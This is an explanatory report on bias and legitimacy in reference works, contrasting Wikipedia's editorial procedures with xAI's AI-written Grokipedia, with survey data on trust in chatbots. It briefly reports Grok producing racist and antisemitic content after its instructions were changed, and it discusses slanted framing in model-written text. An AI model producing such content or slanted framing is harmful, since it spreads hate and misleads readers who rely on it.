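# Bias and Legitimacy in Public Knowledge Curated or Written by AI

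## What it means for curated knowledge to be biased, trusted and legitimate

A public reference is a text that people consult to settle a question of fact, such as an encyclopedia article, a textbook entry or the summary at the top of a page of search results. For most of the past two decades the best-known one online has been Wikipedia, a free, volunteer-written encyclopedia. Software now does a growing part of the work. In *algorithmic curation*, a program selects, ranks or summarises existing material, as search engines and AI assistants do. *Generated reference text* is encyclopedia-style factual prose that a language model writes. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. People draw on both kinds of material when they form views about politics, history, law and health. Critics dispute whether the material is slanted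 and what gives anyone the right to settle its wording.

### One title, two articles

Wikipedia has an article on George Floyd, and so does Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and produces with its language model, Grok. Floyd, a Black man, died in Minneapolis in May 2020 after a white police officer, Derek Chauvin, knelt on his neck for about nine minutes. A jury later convicted Chauvin of murder. The Verge compared the two articles after Grokipedia's launch. Wikipedia's presented Floyd as a man whom a white officer murdered, setting off nationwide protests against police brutality and racism. Grokipedia's first sentence called him "an American man with a lengthy criminal record" and listed convictions for armed robbery, drug possession and theft. The article didn't mention the murder until its fourth sentence. Semafor's *Elon Musk launches 'anti-woke'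 online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025) also noted that Wikipedia's introduction focused on the protests, while Grokipedia's described "riots causing billions in property damage".

The two openings are compatible. Floyd had convictions in Texas, Chauvin murdered him, and in 2020 there were both peaceful marches and a great deal of destruction. But a reader who stops after a few lines will see Floyd as a victim in one article and a criminal in the other. The Journal, an Irish news site, objected that Floyd is famous because of his death, and that nobody would have written an encyclopedia article about his criminal record.

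The opposite complaint, about omission, is older than Grokipedia. On June 1, 2020, Bob Kroll, the head of the Minneapolis police federation, wrote to its members that nobody was telling them about Floyd's "violent criminal history" and that the media would not air it (Snopes, 2020). Omission can slant a text as much as emphasis can. But a biography can include a criminal record without opening with it, so The Journal has the better argument about what belongs in the first sentence.

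Article titles involve the same kind of choice. The Wikipedian's *How Wikipedia Has Responded to the George Floyd Protests* compared Wikipedia's titles for some well-known cases, such as "Shooting of Michael Brown" and "Death of Freddie Gray", and found little coordination between them. Editors had agreed to rename one group of articles on fatal police shootings from "Death of" to "Shooting of" in a discussion of fewer than 600 words. Both words were accurate for every case in the group, but "Death" leaves open whether anybody caused it.

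### Where a slant comes from

The Floyd entries illustrate *framing bias*, a slant in emphasis, order and wording that can occur even when every statement is true. *Source bias* is a slant that comes from which sources a text cites. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes spending a few hours with the AI answer engine on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Its citations came almost entirely from Fox, Just the News, The Epoch Times and The Washington Times. When she asked whether the 2020 election was stolen, the engine nonetheless answered no, which she attributes to its reliance on reports in which Fox grudgingly conceded the point. An answer drawn from a narrow range of sources can therefore be correct, but any error or omission common to those sources will pass into it with nothing to offset it.

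Framing and source bias are both visible, at least in principle, in the finished text. Bias in a language model's output can also be classified by its origin. *Latent bias* is a slant that nobody asked for in the prompt (the instructions and question the model receives). *Prompted bias* is a slant that a user or an operator (the company or person running the service) asked for. This distinction follows Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026). *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* points out that latent bias seldom looks like prejudice. More often the text appears neutral and carries a subtle emphasis. Latent bias can enter at several stages of training, by accident or because developers steered the model, and it can be hard to remove.

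Prompted bias is easier to study, because a researcher can write the prompt. *LLMpedia* (2026), a research project that has language models write an encyclopedia from what they learned in training, gave the same model three sets of editorial instructions. The default asked for a "neutral, evidence-based register". The left-leaning version asked the model to emphasise structural inequality and marginalised perspectives, and the conservative version asked it to emphasise institutional continuity and traditional values. A later paper on the project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), compares the resulting articles by counting politically coloured words from a fixed list. For the subject "Malay people", the articles covered the same facts: Austronesian origins, the sultanates of Malacca and Aceh, and contact with the Dutch East India Company. The left-leaning version had 13 hits for left-leaning words and the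 neutral version had 2, with no change in factual precision.

That measure is crude. It counts terms such as "kinship" and "rulers" as left-leaning, and a tally of vocabulary would largely miss the Floyd case, where so much depends on order. Still, in the comparison, a few lines of instruction changed the framing without changing the measured accuracy, which makes it hard to maintain that a fact-check is enough to show that a text is unbiased.

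Readers usually cannot tell a prompted slant from a latent one. Someone who types a loaded question knows what they asked for, but operators also write standing instructions that users never see. To users, a slant caused by those instructions looks the same as one nobody intended. Shu and colleagues mention an extreme case from 2025, when Grok produced racist and antisemitic material on Musk's social network X after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. People noticed the slant in this case because the output was so crude.

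### Accurate, even-handed, and settled by whom

To call a text biased is to compare it with some idea of neutrality, and there is more than one. Wikipedia's rule, the *neutral point of view*, requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. Editors must therefore judge which sources are reliable, and those who disagree about the sources will also disagree about the proportions. An essay in the British magazine Prospect defines neutrality by process instead, calling content neutral if it is fair enough to survive challenges from several viewpoints. This definition doesn't require an agreed list of sources, but it works only where people with different views take part, because an article that nobody challenges also survives.

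Arguments about encyclopedias often fail to separate whether the text is accurate, whether it is even-handed, and whether the people who settled it were entitled to do so. The opening of Grokipedia's Floyd article is tolerably accurate but far from even-handed. Entitlement is a further question. If a government ministry published a history of a civil war that was correct in every date and fair to both sides, and forbade anyone to publish another, a critic could find no fault in the text and still deny that the ministry was entitled to settle it. Conversely, if a volunteer encyclopedia with open procedures carries a false statement for a week, the mistake is a reason to correct the article, but on its own a poor reason to deny that the volunteers may write it. The questions are still related, since a procedure that produces errors often enough will lose whatever legitimacy it had.

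The third question is about *legitimacy*. In the descriptive sense, a body is legitimate if people accept its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if they have good reason to accept it, which for a public reference means that the person, body or procedure has the right to decide the wording. A survey can measure acceptance but cannot establish that right, because people may accept an authority out of habit or because they know of no alternative, and may reject one that deserves acceptance.

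Trust is similarly distinct from *trustworthiness*. Trust is an attitude that readers hold, whereas trustworthiness means that a source is reliable and honest enough to deserve it. Readers may distrust a reliable source, but for a reference work the more worrying mismatch is high trust in an unreliable one, because a reader who trusts an answer has little motive to check it.

*Contestability* bears on both legitimacy and trustworthiness. A text is contestable when the people it affects can see how its content was decided, challenge it and get an answer. DiResta found false statements about her work in her Grokipedia entry. She writes that on Wikipedia she could post on the article's public discussion page, offer evidence to human editors and appeal, whereas on Grokipedia, in its first weeks, she could send a note to a chatbot.

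Disputes about who should write encyclopedias predate AI-written ones. *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future* (Gildersleve, 2025) lists earlier challengers to Wikipedia, including Citizendium, founded by Wikipedia's estranged co-founder Larry Sanger; the American spinoff Conservapedia; China's Baidu Baike; and Russia's Ruwiki. Each gave editorial control to a different group, and Gildersleve judges their success mostly limited or local.

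### From a published source to an answer

Many people shape a statement about George Floyd before it appears in a chatbot's reply. It begins in a published source, such as a court record or a newspaper report for which a journalist chose what to cover and an editor chose the headline. Wikipedia's volunteers then decide which outlets count as reliable, which facts to take from them and what to put first. Language models rely on this work, and Gildersleve, a lecturer in communications and AI at the University of Exeter, describes them as highly dependent on the open information that Wikipedia and similar projects supply. Gildersleve also notes that Grokipedia took much of its content directly from Wikipedia. DiResta goes further and argues that whoever decides which outlets count as reliable controls what machines, and then people, learn about the world. This is too strong, since Wikipedia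 is one input among many and AI companies can choose how much weight to give it.

The statement can reach a reader from the encyclopedia by two routes. In the first, an AI company includes the article in its training data. The company's staff choose which texts to include and, later in training, which kinds of answer to reward. Training blends Wikipedia's sentence about Floyd with many others into statistical patterns, so an answer based on those patterns alone includes no reliable record of where a claim came from.

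On the second route, a search system fetches pages when someone asks a question, and a model summarises them, often with links. The search company's engineers decide how to rank the pages and whether to show a summary. Google, for example, turns off its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from the Reuters Institute, the journalism research centre at Oxford.

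On either route, the operator's standing instructions and the user's own wording shape the reply, and the reader decides whether to look any further.

Some of these choices are much more visible to outsiders than others. When a Wikipedia editor moves Floyd's convictions up or down the page, the public edit history records the change, and others can object on the talk page. Outsiders normally have no comparable record of how a company reweights its training data or adjusts its ranking. Gildersleve similarly worries that AI summaries reach people without their provenance, while control over access to information concentrates in a few companies with little accountability.

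The last step also affects the first. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, has warned that human visits are falling as people turn to AI summaries and chatbots. Wikipedia depends on those visits for donations and new editors. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* also cites a one-third fall in Google search traffic to news publishers worldwide in the year to November 2025.

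### How many people use these systems, and how far they trust them

Use of generative AI has grown very quickly. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in nine countries, from Argentina to Japan, for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), and co-author Felix Simon summarises the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of respondents now use a standalone system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini every week, up from 34% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. The share who had used AI to get information in the past week rose to 38%, from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

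American figures are close to these. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, about half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

More people come across AI text in search results than seek it out. In Pew's August survey, 77% of US adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, cautions that the rise may partly be due to people noticing the summaries more. Getting news from chatbots is still uncommon. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports from the same survey that 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9%, and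 65% never do.

Trust figures depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In the Reuters Institute's June chapter, which covers dozens of markets, 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots. The share was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Simon's numbers are higher still because they cover only people who use AI for the specific task. Of those who asked it factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used it for news. People who distrust a chatbot are less likely to start using it, and that alone could produce the pattern, so these figures don't show that use increases trust.

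The trust also doesn't seem to rest on a belief that AI is especially reliable. Simon reports that 64% of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they run into inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Trust in the companies is even lower. About six in ten US adults told Pew that they were not confident in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June 2026, 69% trusted AI developers only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. People are accepting answers from companies whose judgement many of them doubt, so rising use is not evidence that the public has granted these companies authority over reference knowledge.

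It is unclear how often readers check the news they get from AI chatbots. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the 4% represents roughly four or five in ten of those users. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news or learn more about its source. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate such habits.

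## How Wikipedia's volunteers settle a neutral text, and who disputes it

Readers who trace an AI answer back to Wikipedia can also look up how its editors arrived at the wording. The English-language edition has about seven million articles and no editor-in-chief. The Wikimedia Foundation raises money and deals with legal threats, but its staff seldom edit articles, and volunteers make most of the rules. When volunteers disagree about the wording of an article, they have to argue about it in public.

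### The rules that editors argue from

Wikipedia's verifiability policy allows editors to add only what a reliable source has already published, even if they are certain that something else is true. Another policy forbids "original research", which includes combining published facts into a conclusion that no source has drawn. The neutral point of view policy governs what editors do when sources disagree, and editors may not set it aside by consensus.

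Much of the neutrality policy concerns attribution. If reliable sources seriously conflict over a claim, editors should attribute it to the people who make it. If no reliable source contests the claim, they should state it as fact, without attribution, because "some scientists think the Earth is round" would suggest a doubt that doesn't exist. Wikipedians describe such unattributed statements as being "in Wikipedia's voice".

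Under Wikipedia's *due weight* policy, the space a view gets depends on its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public or with editors. The policy includes a test that paraphrases a 2003 mailing-list post by Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference texts, and to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong in the main article, even if it is true. By design, then, a correct theory has to win support elsewhere before the article includes it.

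Editors debate the reliability of individual outlets on a public noticeboard and keep a list of the results for those that come up repeatedly. The ratings run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable". Below these are *deprecated* sources, which editors should hardly ever cite; the Daily Mail has been one since 2017. A rating can apply to a single subject. In 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Under Wikipedia's written rules, at least, bias alone doesn't disqualify a source.

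### From an edit to a settled sentence

The article "Gaza genocide" has been through most of the procedure. The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, traces the article's history in a draft. An editor created the page on December 29, 2023, as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Within a week an administrator, a volunteer with extra technical powers, restricted editing to experienced accounts, which normally means those at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits. This restriction is standard for articles on the Arab-Israeli conflict.

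In an ordinary dispute, one editor changes a sentence and another reverses the change. They should then set out their sources on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, either can open a *request for comment*, a neutrally worded question that brings in editors from outside the dispute, usually for about a month. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion and judges which position has the better support in policy. The closer has considerable discretion, because a majority with weak arguments ought to lose. Editors who think the closer got it wrong can ask for a review.

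Taha Yasseri and colleagues (2012) studied Wikipedia edit wars and found that editors could often reach consensus in a reasonable time, even on controversial articles. But the long conflicts frequently ended because one side was exhausted or outnumbered, or because somebody from outside intervened.

Editors change titles through a similar procedure. In mid-2024, they discussed at least three options at length before settling on "Gaza genocide". Opponents have since tried twice to have the page deleted immediately and four times to have it renamed, without success. On October 28, 2025, an administrator locked the page so that only administrators could edit it.

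The Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers elected by other editors, is the last resort, but it rules only on conduct. It can bar someone from a topic for edit warring or misrepresenting sources, but it can't decide whether a sentence about Gaza is neutral. In January 2025 it barred several editors from editing about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) complains that the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. Because the committee doesn't rule on content, a banned editor's sentences stay in place until somebody else challenges them. The ADL has a stake in the matter, as does Tech for Palestine, an advocacy group on the other side, whose *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) accuses the ADL of running a pressure campaign against the encyclopedia.

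### Wales against the editors

On November 2, 2025, Wales opened a discussion on the Gaza article's talk page. He objected that the article stated in Wikipedia's voice that Israel was committing genocide, although the claim was "highly contested". In a CNN interview that aired the next day, he called the article "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time". In 2024, by contrast, when New York magazine asked him about a left-leaning bias, he replied that he found it "pretty hard" to turn up problematic examples, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

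Wales proposed that the article report that governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected the characterization" of Israel's actions as genocide. The journalist Claire Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, describes what followed as an uproar. One editor told him, "Show your homework and argue your position," and added that Wales "is just an editor. No offense." This is formally correct, since Wales has no special editorial privileges, and he gave up his power to ban people in 2022 and his administrator's rights in 2023. But he sits on the Foundation's board and, unlike ordinary editors, could air his complaints about the article on CNN. Some news outlets wrongly reported that he had locked the page himself, when an administrator had done so five days before he posted.

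The most useful exchange on the talk page was about whose disagreement counts. An editor asked why the encyclopedia should weigh the opinions of largely impartial UN and human rights scholars equally with those of "obviously partisan" commentators and governments. "Because that's what neutrality demands," Wales replied, as The Signpost quotes him. (Wales later complained that the draft might misrepresent his views, though it quotes his statement at length.)

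His reply doesn't quite fit the policy, which weighs a view by its prominence in reliable sources. A government's denial that it has committed a crime belongs in the article, but it is weak evidence of how specialists see the question, and many of them have reached a conclusion. A UN commission of inquiry found in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars has taken the same view. Wales has also added a requirement that isn't in the policy. In an interview with GZERO Media (2025), he argued that taking a side would require "nearly unanimity within the community".

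Even so, Wales has a case under the rule on contested claims. Genocide is a legal finding about intent as well as a scholarly judgement. The International Court of Justice, which is hearing South Africa's case against Israel, has ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts but has not found it liable. Some academics reject the label, and the article itself refers to an "increasing consensus" among scholars, which seems inconsistent with stating genocide as fact in the opening sentence. But readers can't tell from Wales's own wording, "described or rejected", which view most specialists favour. A sentence that attributed the finding and indicated the balance of expert opinion would satisfy more of the policy than either version.

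The editors have not adopted one. As of early December 2026, the title is unchanged, and the first sentence has barely changed despite a year of public criticism from the co-founder. The article still begins by describing the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". Since December 2025, editors have added the scholars' association and several governments to the list of those who recognise a genocide, and have specified that the recognition is "in either a legal or scholarly sense". Israel's denial and the academic dissent appear further down the introduction.

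Outside groups have lobbied on both sides. In December 2025 more than 40 advocacy organisations urged the Foundation's board and Wikipedia's editors to "reject and block" the founders' interventions. The Council on American-Islamic Relations published their letter as *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025). The signatories accused Wales of trying to override the editorial process, according to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025). But if the board blocked an editor's argument on a talk page, it would also be overriding that process.

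Deborah Lipstadt, a historian and former US envoy on antisemitism, objects instead to inconsistency between cases. In JNS's *Deborah Lipstadt has ‘lost faith’ in neutrality of Wikipedia*, she complains that a page listing genocides includes Gaza but neither Hamas's attacks of October 7, 2023, nor mass killings of Christians in Nigeria. Wikipedia's procedure is poorly suited to fixing such inconsistency because editors settle each dispute separately, with whoever chooses to take part, much as they did with the uncoordinated titles on police killings.

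### Measuring the slant

One article can't show whether Wikipedia as a whole leans to one side, a charge that Republicans in Congress began to investigate in August 2025. The best-known measurements come from Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School, who borrowed a method for measuring newspaper slant. The method starts with phrases that one American party uses in Congress more than the other. For example, "civil rights" and "trade deficit" count as Democratic, and "border security" and "illegal immigration" as Republican. Greenstein and Zhu scored each article by which of these phrases it contained.

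In a 2012 study of 28,382 Wikipedia articles on US politics, as they stood in January 2011, Greenstein and Zhu found that the older articles mostly leaned Democratic and the newer ones were closer to neutral. Revising an article did little to change its slant. The average moved toward neutral because editors added new articles with contrasting views.

Their next study compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles with the Encyclopædia Britannica's articles on the same subjects. About 73% of the Wikipedia articles contained loaded phrases, compared with 34% of Britannica's. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, especially on civil rights, corporations and government, although those on immigration tended the other way. The gap in bias was smaller for articles with more revisions. It nearly disappeared when measured per word, because Wikipedia's articles are longer. The headline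 result is therefore much less striking, though someone who reads the whole of the longer article still encounters more loaded phrases.

Phrase counts can't distinguish an article that endorses a phrase from one that quotes it. The figures are also old. Editors have rewritten a great deal since 2011, and most of their list of rated sources dates from after that.

David Rozado's 2024 analysis for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, used a language model to measure sentiment in Wikipedia articles. Rozado collected 1,628 politically charged terms, mainly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and institutions, and found the paragraphs in which Wikipedia mentions them. GPT-3.5 then labelled the sentiment towards each term in a random sample of these paragraphs. Right-of-centre figures tended to appear in somewhat more negative contexts than left-of-centre ones. This held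 for US presidents, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and leaders of Western countries, among others, but not for British MPs or American think tanks.

However, an article can be negative without being biased. A fair article about a politician convicted of fraud will contain more negative sentences than a fair article about one with a clean record. Rozado's method doesn't measure what the people did, and the model that assigned the labels may itself have been slanted. The finding is good evidence of a difference in tone, but it doesn't show how much of that difference is unfair.

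Krebs and colleagues (2023) compared articles on controversial topics across several reference sites and found no significantly greater slant in Wikipedia than in Britannica, while the openly partisan RationalWiki and Conservapedia were less balanced. Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2015) experimentally added properly sourced positive and negative facts to the biographies of US senators. Editors removed the negative facts more often and faster, whichever party the senator belonged to, so a left-right scale would miss this kind of slant. The difference didn't appear for senators who had retired or died, which suggests that people with an interest in a sitting politician guard the page.

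### Proportion, balance and the list of sources

Wikipedia's defenders can accept most of these numbers and still deny that they show a breach of neutrality. The policy requires articles to represent views in proportion to their support in reliable sources, not to give the two American parties equal weight, so a scale whose zero lies midway between the parties doesn't measure whether an article complies. If reliable sources overwhelmingly reject a claim that many Republicans believe, an article that follows the policy will lean away from the Republicans on that scale.

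This reply is good if the sources are well chosen, but critics say they aren't. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, calls the number of heavily restricted left-wing sources "very small". The magazine agrees that editors have marked far more right-wing outlets as questionable, though editors also treat Daily Kos, Alternet and CounterPunch with caution. Wales attributes the difference to quality: "The Right tends to have a few more low-quality sources out there." He suggests that right-wing billionaires should fund some better ones.

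If Wales were entirely right, the lean should disappear when equally reliable outlets are compared. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza tested this in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024), using millions of citations. They found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal news media that remained after they controlled for the outlets' factual reliability, so quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, their controls rely on outside ratings of the news media, which a critic who distrusts Wikipedia's list may also distrust. DiResta argues in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the real fight is over who writes the rules about sources. She seems to be right, because editors who disagree about one article can appeal to a policy, but there is no agreed authority to settle a dispute about the sources.

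Sverrir Steinsson (2023), in the American Political Science Review, found that Wikipedia's editors gradually reinterpreted the neutrality policy and took firmer positions against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, while many editors sympathetic to fringe views left. In his view, this made Wikipedia more credible but also made it appear to lean liberal in US politics. Sanger agrees that the policy changed and regards this as a betrayal.

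### Sanger's theses and his ban

Sanger helped to start Wikipedia in 2001 and left the following year. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, notes that he originally complained that the project didn't reserve editing for experts and other authorities. Over the past five to ten years he has instead attacked it as left-wing propaganda, mainly because its articles don't cite publications such as Fox News and the Daily Mail as much as he would like. Deferring to experts, as he first wanted, would often entrench the academic opinion that he now wants to dislodge.

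In September 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger published Nine Theses on his website. He proposed to end decisions by "consensus", allow competing articles on the same subject, abolish source blacklists and restore Wikipedia's original neutrality policy. He also proposed to repeal "Ignore all rules", which lets editors disregard a rule that stops them from improving the encyclopedia. His other proposals were to identify Wikipedia's leaders, let the public rate articles, end indefinite blocking and create a legislature for editorial policy.

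Sanger wants to forbid articles from taking sides on divisive topics "even if one side is dominant in academia or mainstream media". His rule would have settled the Gaza dispute in Wales's favour. Editors would also no longer have to rank newspapers by trustworthiness, and people of many persuasions could expect to find their own view stated fairly. But somebody would still have to decide which topics are divisive. If the test were how many people disagree, an article could not state as fact that vaccines don't cause autism, however strong the evidence, as long as enough people believed that they do.

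Sanger then tried to organise for change from within by proposing WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who work together on a subject or a type of problem. In June 2026, while editors were debating whether to recognise the project, he shared a link to the debate with his roughly 91,000 followers on X. "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor," he wrote, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. When a follower asked whether he could still join, Sanger replied that if he answered, "the playground moms who rule Wikipedia" might block him.

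Wikipedia forbids *canvassing*, which includes recruiting people to a discussion because of the side they are likely to take. The rule is there because whoever turns up makes the decision, so someone with a large following can swamp the discussion. On June 22, after a discussion among editors, an administrator declared a "clear consensus" to ban Sanger from the site. Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026), in *An exclusive club*, quote the reasons: he had canvassed, he was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia", and many editors feared that he was calling for people to expose administrators' identities. Some editors wanted only to bar him from certain topics or pages, but this didn't gain consensus.

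Sanger called the proceedings a "kangaroo court" in which a mob acted without formal charges, a designated prosecutor or a separate judge. He told 404 Media that the same mob had punished him for trying to bring in intellectually diverse editors. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who had warned him about similar conduct two months earlier, replied that Sanger was trying to turn an open community discussion into a "pseudo-legalistic process". Such discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but one administrator imposed the ban before then. It was lifted, and another administrator reimposed it about ten hours later, once the 72 hours had passed.

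Editors still disagree about Sanger's ban. In the comments beneath Bri and colleagues' report, one editor compares it to punishment for a crime he had not yet committed, and argues that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough. Another replies that his threats to Wikipedia and its editors were credible. A volunteer had already pointed out that governments have jailed editors whose names became known.

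The canvassing is hard to deny, since the post was public and went to an audience that Sanger had spent years turning against Wikipedia. The severity of the ban is more debatable, and his complaint about procedure has some merit, because the editors he had attacked were free to take part in judging him. The ban is also weak evidence about whether he is right that the encyclopedia leans left. Some research supports his stated aim. Feng Shi and colleagues (2019) found that articles by politically mixed groups of editors scored higher on Wikipedia's own quality scale than those by like-minded groups or by moderates. However, those editors had chosen to work on articles together and may not resemble a bloc of recruits from X.

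### Keeping language models out of the articles

Talk-page arguments can settle a dispute only if someone will defend the disputed sentence and can show where it came from. Language models can produce fluent text whose citations don't support it or don't exist, and other volunteers then have to check every line. Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. In August 2025, editors approved a faster way to delete articles suspected of being AI-generated.

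A narrow guideline followed on November 24, 2025. As Willison (2025) quotes it, editors should not use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", but they could still add AI text to existing pages. On March 20, 2026, editors extended the restriction to existing pages, by a vote that Quartz reports as 40 to 2. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the explanation that reports to administrators were increasingly about language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed".

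The March 22 version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content" because the results often violate core content policies. It is formally a content guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows for exceptions, although news reports generally called it a policy. One of its two written exceptions lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. By March 27 the wording had been tightened to permit only "basic copyedits", according to the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). According to the guideline, even a request for light editing is risky because a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

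Editors may also use models to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules. They must know both languages well enough to check the result, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*. Each edition of Wikipedia sets its own policy. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German edition had already adopted a comprehensive ban, with the support of almost two-thirds of voters.

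The stated reasons for Wikipedia's rule against AI-generated content concern accuracy and workload more than political slant, and the rule does not address the biases of human editors. It does keep a person answerable for each sentence, which matters when another editor asks for the source. It also shows how few people can set a rule for seven million articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes overwhelming support in a discussion involving "more than 40 editors". Anyone with an account could have joined, but most readers would never have known about the discussion.

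Enforcement is difficult because some people naturally write like a language model. Under the guideline, administrators therefore need more than stylistic evidence before they punish anyone, and should consider whether the text complies with the content policies. Since September 2026, the editing software has also warned users who paste in text with hidden traces of a major chatbot. These measures do not apply outside Wikipedia, and its licence lets other publishers copy and alter its articles, as Grokipedia has done on a large scale.

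## How Grokipedia's content differs from Wikipedia's

xAI put Grokipedia online on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles. That was only about 12% of the number in English Wikipedia, but xAI had mostly picked popular subjects: the Wikipedia versions of the same articles drew 69% of that site's page views in October. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and he promised that his own encyclopedia would pursue "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". The day after the launch he predicted that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", according to Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*. Because the two encyclopedias have hundreds of thousands of titles in common, researchers could set the articles side by side.

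### Copied articles and rewritten ones

Musk said that programmers had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", as Adair (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. Grok did this very unevenly. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly the whole site within three days of its launch and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice saying that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did this research independently.)

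To measure how much Grok had changed, they cut each article into short passages and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated how close each Grokipedia passage was to its nearest match in Wikipedia, with 1 as the maximum. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and those without it 0.77. An article without the notice can still copy Wikipedia. The one on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station reproduced Wikipedia's opening sentences, including the faulty phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

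Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, found a similar split with a different method. In November 2025, they matched 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles to Grokipedia articles. For each pair they computed eight measures of similarity in vocabulary, phrases, meaning and style. The measures were so strongly correlated that a single combined score captured 94% of the variation. The scores fell into two clusters, with 34% of the pairs very similar and 66% clearly different.

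In the similar pairs, the two versions were almost equal in length and reading difficulty. In the divergent pairs, Grokipedia's articles averaged 8,983 words and Wikipedia's 6,915. A standard readability formula put Wikipedia's prose at an American eleventh-grade level and Grokipedia's at the level of someone finishing a university degree. Grokipedia had about 21 references per thousand words in both groups, compared with about 35 for Wikipedia.

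Grok rewrote articles on contested subjects more often than others. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked up 2,056 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, and 93% of them lacked the adaptation notice, compared with about 44% of all Grokipedia articles. In a random sample, most articles on biology, computing and sport had the notice, while most on politics, history, religion and people's lives did not. Wikipedia's best-rated articles were also among those Grok was most likely to rewrite. An average over all of Grokipedia is therefore a poor guide to how it treats politics.

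Grokipedia has also changed since these measurements. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found that the average length of 1,394 articles on politicians dropped from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. Complaints about the launch version's length may no longer apply as strongly.

### What the articles cite

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias' citations against Wikipedia's list of rated sources. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Blacklisted sites, to which Wikipedia normally blocks new links, were a tiny fraction of the citations in both, but 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one, compared with 0.6% of the Wikipedia versions. Among articles without the adaptation notice, the figures were 11.7% and 0.9%. Grokipedia had 42 citations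 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site Infowars, while Wikipedia had none to either.

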